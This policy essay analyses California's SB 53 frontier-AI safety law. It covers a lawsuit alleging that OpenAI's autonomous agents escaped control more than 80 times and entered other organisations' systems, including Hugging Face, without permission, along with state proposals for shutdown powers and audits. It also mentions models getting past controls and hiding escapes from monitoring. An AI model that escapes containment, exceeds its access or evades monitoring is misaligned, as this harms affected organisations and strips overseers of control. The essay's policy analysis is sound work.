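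Darren Kimura, head of the AI control company AI Squared, accepted that stricter rules might be necessary but told Quiroz-Gutierrez that they could create a "moat" around OpenAI by forcing smaller competitors to pay for more staff and technology. OpenAI made a similar point in 2025 while arguing for fewer state rules, writing that "early-stage teams often cannot" absorb compliance costs.

How much the moat matters depends on which companies the rules cover. If only companies above the $500 million threshold had to monitor their models, the smallest start-ups would avoid the cost, and OpenAI would mostly be raising costs for itself and its large rivals. Kimura's objection would be stronger if the rules applied to every frontier developer.

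Others questioned OpenAI's motives. A journalist at Business Insider suggested that the company could advertise how powerful its unreleased models were and then take credit for slowing them down. Calvin found OpenAI's claim that it had supported SB 53 "a little funny", but welcomed the request because many policymakers were still surprised to learn that a model could be dangerous before its release.

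The request came in the last days of the legislative session, when it was unclear whether lawmakers had time to act. OpenAI didn't say whether it would monitor its models in this way if the law didn't change. A public promise to do so would have helped show how much its willingness to monitor depended on its rivals facing the same rule.

### The Attorney General's lawsuit

Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. News reports describe two legal claims, neither under SB 53.

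California's first claim against OpenAI uses the state's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about the safety of its development and testing, and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. The second claim is that OpenAI's unsafe testing is a public nuisance, meaning it harms or threatens a community or a considerable number of people.

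SB 53 could still play a part in the first claim. California courts allow a plaintiff to base a claim of an "unlawful" practice on the violation of another statute, so Bonta could argue that OpenAI violated the Unfair Competition Law by violating SB 53. The reports don't mention this argument. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) refers only to "unfair" and "fraudulent" practices, and the state is seeking the Unfair Competition Law's penalty of up to $2,500 per violation rather than SB 53's maximum of $1 million. Until it is clear whether the complaint relies on SB 53, the case can't show whether the Act is working or whether prosecutors find it useless.

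The smaller penalty per violation doesn't necessarily mean a smaller total, because the number of violations matters far more here than the amount charged for each. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of autonomous agents more than 80 times during testing. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalty would be 80 × $2,500 = $200,000 for each defendant. But if a court found that OpenAI had misled a million customers and counted each customer as a violation, the total would be $2.5 billion.

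Bonta also wants the judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from them. For a company with OpenAI's revenue, an order that restricts how it trains and tests models could be a much greater threat than either law's fines.

The figure of more than 80 incidents suggests that the public had seen only a small part of the problem, although it comes from OpenAI's own account and is not a count of confirmed cyberattacks. OpenAI gave this information to a prosecutor who was investigating the company and had subpoenaed it in October. Such an investigation is closer to the regulatory surveillance in Short and Toffel's study than anything SB 53 routinely provides.

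CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri as saying that the lawsuit appeared to "single out OpenAI over a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab". He said the company had made an extensive effort to understand and correct the problem and would keep working with Bonta's office. At the time of these reports, no court had ruled on either claim.

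### California's proposals for a stronger law

Two days after Bonta sued, Governor Newsom released *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a state report with recommendations from a four-person expert panel. He had ordered it in September, after the escapes at OpenAI and Anthropic. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) notes that some of the ideas he asked officials to consider, including an emergency "kill switch", had been in the bill he vetoed in 2024.

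The most important recommendation is that the state, "not companies themselves", should set baseline safety standards. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends this, and also says that independent testers should check models throughout training, development and deployment. State standards would deal with SB 53's central weakness, that a developer can comply with a framework that promises very little. For example, a standard could require a laboratory to test a model for biological risks with its safeguards switched off and specify how much time the laboratory must have, so that the developer couldn't avoid the test by changing its framework.

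Newsom himself made the main argument against such standards when he vetoed SB 1047. He said the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of a large system, whether or not it was used in a risky setting, CBS News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes first-in-nation AI safety bill* reported. Fixed tests can also become out of date as models improve. The new proposal would draw on national and international standards, which might help, but someone would still have to revise the tests quickly. Kimura's worry about small companies also becomes more serious because the governor wants the standards to apply to all AI developers.

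The panel also recommends that California license auditors and revoke the licence of any that lose their independence or technical skill. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers so they can keep working with them. CalMatters reports that the panel therefore wants the state to consider assigning auditors to developers.

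Several of the largest developers strongly opposed SB 1047, which would have required outside audits. They may object again, particularly to giving a state-appointed outsider access to their most secret models. There may also be too few qualified auditors. If the best experts already work with the leading developers, the state may have to choose between auditors who know the systems well and auditors with no ties to the companies. The panel would also make audits more expensive by adding a surcharge to auditors' fees to fund CalCompute, a public computing programme.

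The panel proposes widening the range of incidents that developers must report and shortening the deadline for reporting a critical safety incident from 15 days to 48 hours. The wider range matters more. A shorter deadline alone wouldn't close the gap that the July intrusion exposed, since developers don't have to report an incident that doesn't meet the definition. Newsom's September order had asked for ways to include "a range of loss-of-control incidents".

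Developers may know very little after 48 hours. In July, OpenAI connected the attack to its own models only after Hugging Face had stopped it. The state could accept a short first report and ask for details later. A broad definition could also produce so many reports of minor escapes that officials miss the serious ones. The law would need to distinguish a model that reached a forbidden website from one that attacked another company.

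A fine under SB 53 punishes a developer after the event, but the law gives no official the power to stop a dangerous system. The panel would require developers of large systems to demonstrate that they can shut their models down, and would let the state order an immediate shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous model.

An official could order a shutdown because of a false alarm and interrupt work at the many businesses that may rely on the model. A shutdown order would also be of little use against a stolen model running on someone else's computers. In July, California couldn't have ordered the right company to act until somebody knew whose agents were attacking Hugging Face, so the shutdown power depends heavily on fast reporting and good monitoring.

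The panel would also protect people who report dangers after leaving a developer, and contractors who do so, whom SB 53 leaves out. An outside tester may be the first to notice that a developer has ignored a result. Former employees may be freer to speak, but a developer might fear that they will reveal trade secrets or pursue old grievances.

The panel's most novel proposal concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design more capable successors without human input. Developers would have to disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development, and the state could cap this work. SB 53 sets no such limit. A cap would be hard to define because engineers already use AI for ordinary programming. Developers would also argue that a cap would help competitors outside California's reach.

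Neither the governor's announcement nor CalMatters' list of the recommendations includes a higher fine. If the state set the standards and used independent auditors, developers would have fewer ways to avoid a penalty, which would raise the expected cost of a breach. But the largest developers could still find it cheaper to pay $1 million than to delay a release, so the proposals would rely mainly on auditors, public pressure and the shutdown power.

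The report changes nothing until lawmakers act, and a federal law could override whatever they pass. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December 2026. Anthropic said it was encouraged by the recommendations on independent evaluation. Xavier Becerra, the governor-elect, promised to work quickly with the Legislature on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority", but his statement, as CalMatters quoted it, didn't mention state-set standards or licensed auditors.

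## How far findings from chemical plants apply to AI developers

Until lawmakers act on the panel's proposals, California will rely on documents that developers write themselves. Most of the evidence on how companies treat such documents comes from manufacturers that chose to join a programme and could leave it, whereas the largest AI developers can't opt out of SB 53. There are also few of these developers, and there is so far no record to study of the disasters they promise to prevent. Two cases that are closer in some of these respects are the American states that compelled plants to write pollution plans and the nuclear power industry.

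### When nobody can stay out

A study that compares members with non-members can at best measure a programme's effect on firms that were willing to join. A law also binds unwilling firms, which may respond differently.

Suppose ten firms each have the same number of accidents. Four willingly join a safety code, which cuts their accidents by 10%. The other six stay out because their plants are harder to fix, and the code would cut their accidents by only 2% if they had to follow it. A perfect study of the voluntary programme would find a 10% reduction, but a law covering all ten firms would achieve only 5.2%. The study could also underestimate the law's effect. If the six had stayed out because they were neglecting cheap repairs, the code might cut their accidents by 20%, and the law would achieve a 16% reduction.

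The findings about voluntary programmes therefore carry over to a law to different degrees:

| Finding | Does it apply to SB 53? |
|---|---|
| Dirtier firms were likelier to join Responsible Care | No, because a large developer has no choice about joining |
| Members cleaned up no faster when nobody punished them | Only as a warning of what may happen if developers expect no penalty |
| Firms that set their own targets could keep every promise without improving | Yes, because developers also write their own promises |
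| Certified plants complied better with air pollution law | Partly: an auditor can still catch lapses, but developers can rewrite the promises that the auditor checks |
| Accidents may have fallen because preventing them served the firms' own interests | Yes, if that explanation is right, because those interests don't depend on membership |

Even a compulsory rule leaves firms some choice, because it needs thresholds and a firm may be able to stay below them. A plant that uses 10,100 pounds of a listed chemical in a year must report its releases to the Toxics Release Inventory. If it cuts its use to 9,900 pounds, it no longer has to report them, although it pollutes almost as much. *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure* (Stavins and Miller, 2004) reports that this effect may explain up to 40% of the apparent fall in releases in Massachusetts.

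A smaller AI developer might stop training just short of the threshold of 10^26 operations, but a leading one could hardly do so and keep up with its rivals. Large developers have more discretion over what they report than over whether they cross the threshold. For example, a developer could conclude that a model got past a control without deceiving anyone, so there was nothing to report.

### Compulsory plans in fourteen states

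In the early 1990s, fourteen American states began requiring industrial plants to plan how to use fewer toxic chemicals. The laws let each plant set its own pollution targets but required it to review its operations and develop its own measures. Researchers call this approach management-based regulation. These laws resemble SB 53 more closely than Responsible Care does, because the state required a plan and the firm decided what to put in it.

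In *Are management-based regulations effective?* (2007), the economist Lori Snyder Bennear tested whether such laws work. Her data followed just over 31,000 manufacturing plants over time, so she could compare how much plants changed in states with the laws and in states without them.

Coglianese and Nash report in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that plants under the planning laws reduced their toxic releases by nearly 60,000 pounds more than comparable plants did. These plants were also more likely to cut waste at its source, by changing a process or a material.

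A plan with no required target can still change what a firm does. Coglianese and Nash explain that looking for improvements costs money, so firms can miss some that would pay for themselves. Suppose an engineer's study would cost a plant $6,000 and has an even chance of finding a way to save $10,000 worth of solvent. The expected saving is only $5,000, so the manager doesn't commission the study. If the law requires the study and it finds the saving, the manager has good reason to use it.

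The same thing could happen at an AI developer. A compulsory review of internal use might reveal that hundreds of employees can switch off a model's monitoring, a problem the company could fix in an afternoon. But this explanation gives no reason to expect a company to make expensive changes. Many participants at the conference that Coglianese and Nash describe thought that the biggest environmental improvements required large investments or a different business strategy. For an AI developer, the equivalent might be delaying a release by three months.

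Bennear's study is still the best evidence that compulsory, self-written plans can improve conduct, but it has limits. States chose whether to pass these laws, and those that did may also have pressed plants to clean up in other ways. Massachusetts, for instance, charged fees and gave plants technical help. The study's estimate counts pounds without weighting them for toxicity, unlike King and Lenox's. An average reduction also doesn't show whether plants kept improving after they had made the cheapest changes.

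The estimate may also be too high if planning led some plants to drop just below the reporting thresholds. The 40% figure for Massachusetts can't simply be subtracted, though, because plants in states without planning laws could also fall below the thresholds.

The most important limit on applying Bennear's results to SB 53 is that the laws she studied only required plants to write plans, while SB 53 also fines developers for breaking theirs. Her comparison doesn't test the effect of such a fine. A fine could lead developers to follow their plans more closely or to promise less in them, so SB 53 could have a larger or smaller effect than the one she found.

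Other research on management-based programmes has had mixed results. Coglianese and Nash report a survey of 3,200 facilities, some of which had adopted management systems because their customers insisted. Managers at these facilities reported more progress on energy use, recycling and spills than managers at facilities without such systems, but no more in other areas. The survey relied on the managers' own reports. Coglianese and Nash conclude that management-based programmes deserve more use but are too unreliable to be the main way of protecting the environment.

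Regulators of dangerous industries often combine fixed rules with plans that companies write themselves. American pipeline companies must write their own programmes for preventing damage, because the risks on a farm differ from those in a suburb. They must also all join a system that lets people check for pipes before digging. The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (2018) describes similar combinations for offshore oil in Britain and the United States, where plans fill the gaps between specific rules. SB 53 requires AI developers to write plans but has no such rules to accompany them.

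Frontier AI has many of the features that make management-based regulation attractive. Stavins and Miller expect this kind of regulation to be more cost-effective than the alternatives when firms differ greatly, the risk is uncertain and hard to measure, and a regulator would need a lot of information to write the rules itself. Coglianese and Lazer reach a similar view in *Management-Based Regulation*. But if nobody can measure a risk well, which is a good reason to let developers write the plans, it is also hard to find out whether the plans work.

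### The nuclear comparison

In 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations the same year. Ellis (2015), in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, describes an industry that had suffered a severe loss of public trust, 97 plant cancellations and billions of dollars in lost capital.

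Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the best-known account of what followed, describes how the industry transformed the way it ran its plants, and treats self-regulation as a surprising success. The title refers to the operators' shared fate. A careful operator in Illinois could lose public support, and perhaps its business, because of a careless one in Pennsylvania.

The institute relies mostly on peer pressure to get operators to fix the problems its inspectors find, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). Its inspections later began to affect insurance premiums too, through its link with Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the industry's mutual insurer. Because the operators own the insurer together, they share the cost when one of them has an accident. This gives each operator a financial reason, which members of the chemical association never had, to want the others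 inspected strictly.

The institute also did work that the government had largely left alone. According to an earlier report from the National Academies, federal rules barely covered how utilities organised and managed their plants. In the early 1980s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission considered stricter rules, while the industry took on operator training and other matters itself.

AI developers share some of the conditions behind the institute's success:

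| Condition | Nuclear operators | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Few firms | Yes | Yes |
| Rare but severe accidents | Yes | Many experts expect them |
| A shared reputation | Yes, especially after 1979 | In part |
| Inspection by peers | Yes, through the institute | No |
| A regulator that can stop operations | Yes | Not under SB 53 |
| A shared financial stake in safety | Yes, through the mutual insurer | Not under SB 53 |

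Whether AI developers share a reputation is debatable. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that a disaster at one company would hurt every developer's reputation, because the public is already pessimistic about AI. California's governor sought stronger rules for the whole industry after the escapes of 2026, which supports this view. But people who use ChatGPT every day know which company makes it, while few people could name the maker of the solvent in their paint. After a modest failure, customers might just move to a competitor, which would gain from the accident.

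Competition is also the main obstacle to peer inspection. American utilities mostly sold electricity in separate territories in 1979, so an operator lost little by letting another company's engineers into its control room. If OpenAI invited Anthropic's engineers to inspect an unreleased model, it would show its plans to a rival. The industry could hire neutral inspectors instead, but the people who understand these systems best mostly work for the developers.

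The economists Wolak and Taylor, who compare nuclear power with finance, also warn that some methods of controlling risk can't or shouldn't be transferred between industries. They attribute part of the nuclear industry's success to the institute's comprehensive monitoring and strong incentives, which a few meetings between AI companies would not reproduce.

Every American nuclear operator belongs to the institute, so researchers can't measure its effect by comparing members with non-members, as they did for Responsible Care. Operators may have become safer because of the institute, the federal regulator, the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 or more experience. The institute's history shows that an industry can police itself seriously with a regulator's backing, but not how much of that self-policing would remain without the regulator, or how an industry behaves before a major accident.

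### Too few disasters to count

The Environmental Law Institute's *Beyond Compliance* (2001) reports that King and Lenox had 22,476 yearly observations of individual chemical plants, each recording what a named plant had released. Even chemical accidents are common enough to study, since Coglianese and Nash mention an analysis of nearly 2,000.

Catastrophes of the kind that SB 53 defines should be far rarer. Suppose the whole industry has a 2% chance of causing one each year, and the law cuts this to 1%. Halving the risk would be a great success, but it would be very hard to detect. The chance of ten years with no catastrophe would be about 82% (0.98¹⁰) without the law and about 90% (0.99¹⁰) with it.

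Researchers might study smaller incidents instead, but these may have different causes from major accidents. The National Academies' report on high-hazard industries warns that reducing ordinary workplace injuries on an oil platform may do little to prevent an explosion. Similarly, a developer could stop its chatbot from giving rude or false answers without making it harder to use in developing a biological weapon.

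California's annual summary of incidents will combine developers' figures without naming them. If one developer's incidents rise from two to eight while another's fall from eight to two, the total stays at ten and readers can't see either change. State researchers may be able to see more. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that officials can share the reports with the governor, the Legislature, the federal government and other state agencies, after considering risks to trade secrets and security.

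Anonymity also removes some of the pressure on developers. Releases of the chemicals in the Toxics Release Inventory fell by 45% between 1988 and 1995. Archon Fung and Dara O'Rourke attribute the inventory's success to the way it let citizens and campaign groups put pressure on polluters. They could do this because the records named each plant. (Some of the fall may again be due to thresholds.)

AI capabilities also change too quickly for simple comparisons over time. A pound of arsenic was as poisonous in 1996 as in 1987, but a safeguard that was adequate for one AI model may not be for the next. Suppose a filter lets through 5 of every 100 dangerous requests, and each answer gives an attacker one unit of help. Two years later, a better filter lets through only 1 in 100, but each answer from the new model gives ten units of help. The filter now lets through 80% fewer dangerous requests,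 yet the help reaching attackers has doubled from 5 units to 10. An evaluation must therefore distinguish how hard a developer is working on safety from how dangerous its models are.

The small number of developers is just as serious a problem. If SB 53 had no effect and each of six developers were equally likely to get better or worse, there would be an 11% chance that at least five would get better. Researchers could count promises instead of companies, but the same lawyers may have written all the promises in a framework, so a hundred promises aren't a hundred independent observations. The companies aren't independent either, because they watch each other and react to the same news. Studying them for longer would help, but new laws and new models would change the conditions in the meantime.

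### Evaluating SB 53

Brookings' *What Is California's AI Safety Law?* presents the Act as a way to build the evidence for later regulation. That works only if someone collects evidence of whether developers changed their conduct. No single measure would be enough, but researchers could combine four.

Researchers could collect every dated version of every AI developer's safety framework since 2023 and score how strict each promise is. "An independent laboratory will test every new model before release" would get a high score. It would lose points if the developer added "where feasible" or limited it to some models. Two people should score each text separately, without seeing its date or the company's name where possible, and compare their results.

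The choice of starting date can affect the result of a comparison. Coglianese and Nash describe a federal programme for metal finishers that began in 1998 but measured progress from 1992, so it could seem to have caused improvements that firms had made before it existed. Some AI developers loosened their frameworks before SB 53, and comparing only the last version before the Act with the first one after it would miss those changes. The whole measure is also limited because it covers what companies write, and a developer may do more or less than it promises.

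To measure whether a developer follows its own framework, an auditor could choose promises from it at random and ask for proof that the developer kept them, such as the date of a laboratory's report. But a developer could get a perfect score by promising very little, so the auditor should also check a fixed list of perhaps twenty practices at every developer, whether or not its framework mentions them. If a developer deleted its promise of outside testing and stopped the tests, its compliance score would stay the same but its score on the fixed list would fall.

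To use this measure, researchers would need access that SB 53 doesn't provide. The July 2025 version of the bill would have required yearly compliance audits from 2030, which the California Assembly committee chose to give the auditing industry time to grow, but the final Act doesn't include them. For now, the state has to rely on whistleblowers to learn whether developers are complying, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB-53 Passes the Legislature*. Starting in 2028, Illinois's audits could supply some of the information if researchers can see the results, but there would still be no equivalent audits from before SB 53.

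A near miss is an event that could have caused serious harm but didn't, such as a model escaping its test environment but being stopped before it reaches another company. Near misses should be much more common than catastrophes. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes a proposal that developers decide in advance which events they will report. That would make it harder to explain an event away afterwards, though researchers would need every developer to use the same list.

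Near-miss reports are hard to interpret because a careful developer may report more of them by noticing more. Similarly, *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* argues that closer monitoring can raise or lower the releases that plants report, depending on whether regulators can check the figures.

Outside testers could stage harmless escapes to estimate how many real ones a developer misses. Suppose that in one year a developer reports 10 of 20 staged escapes and 50 real ones. It appears to catch half, so the true number of real escapes is probably about 100. The next year it reports 18 of 20 staged escapes and 72 real ones, which suggests about 80 real escapes in total. Reports of real escapes have risen by 44% even though the estimated number of escapes has fallen by about 20%. The estimate will be too low if real escapes are harder to notice than staged ones,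 which seems likely when a model is trying to hide.

Researchers need a comparison group to estimate how developers would have changed without the Act. *Voluntary Pollution Reductions* (Innes and Sam, 2008) describes how one study found that a federal programme called 33/50 had significantly reduced pollution, while a later study argued that the effect disappeared after allowing for changes over time. Researchers could easily make the same mistake with AI, because safety practices are changing everywhere.

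Bennear's method of comparing states won't work for AI developers, because they train a model once and release it across the country, whereas a chemical plant operates in one state. The most obvious alternative is to compare large developers with those below SB 53's revenue or training thresholds, or with foreign developers that don't offer their models in California. If the average framework score fell by three points among large developers and by two points among the others, SB 53 would account for at most about one point of the large developers' fall.

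Smaller developers differ from the leaders in more than their legal duties, and they may copy the leaders' frameworks. The California Legislature noted in the Act that smaller developers might pose catastrophic risks in future and need further legislation, so the law may soon cover this comparison group too.

Researchers could also compare each company's promises about the catastrophic risks that SB 53 covers with its promises about safety problems that the law doesn't cover, such as chatbots that encourage self-harm. If only the promises about covered risks became vaguer, fear of liability would be a more likely cause than a general loss of interest in safety. However, lawsuits and other laws also affect how companies handle self-harm, and a safety team may do less work on one problem because it has to do more on another.

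Most of this requires someone to start early. *Retrospective Analyses Are Hard*, a study of federal rules on toxic air pollution, found that the rules led to little or no additional reduction in pollution at plants in three industries. It also discusses how the government should prepare for later evaluations. Researchers have lost the chance to audit developers before SB 53 took effect. They can still collect old frameworks before companies take them offline, and agree on a list of practices and near misses before Illinois's audits begin.
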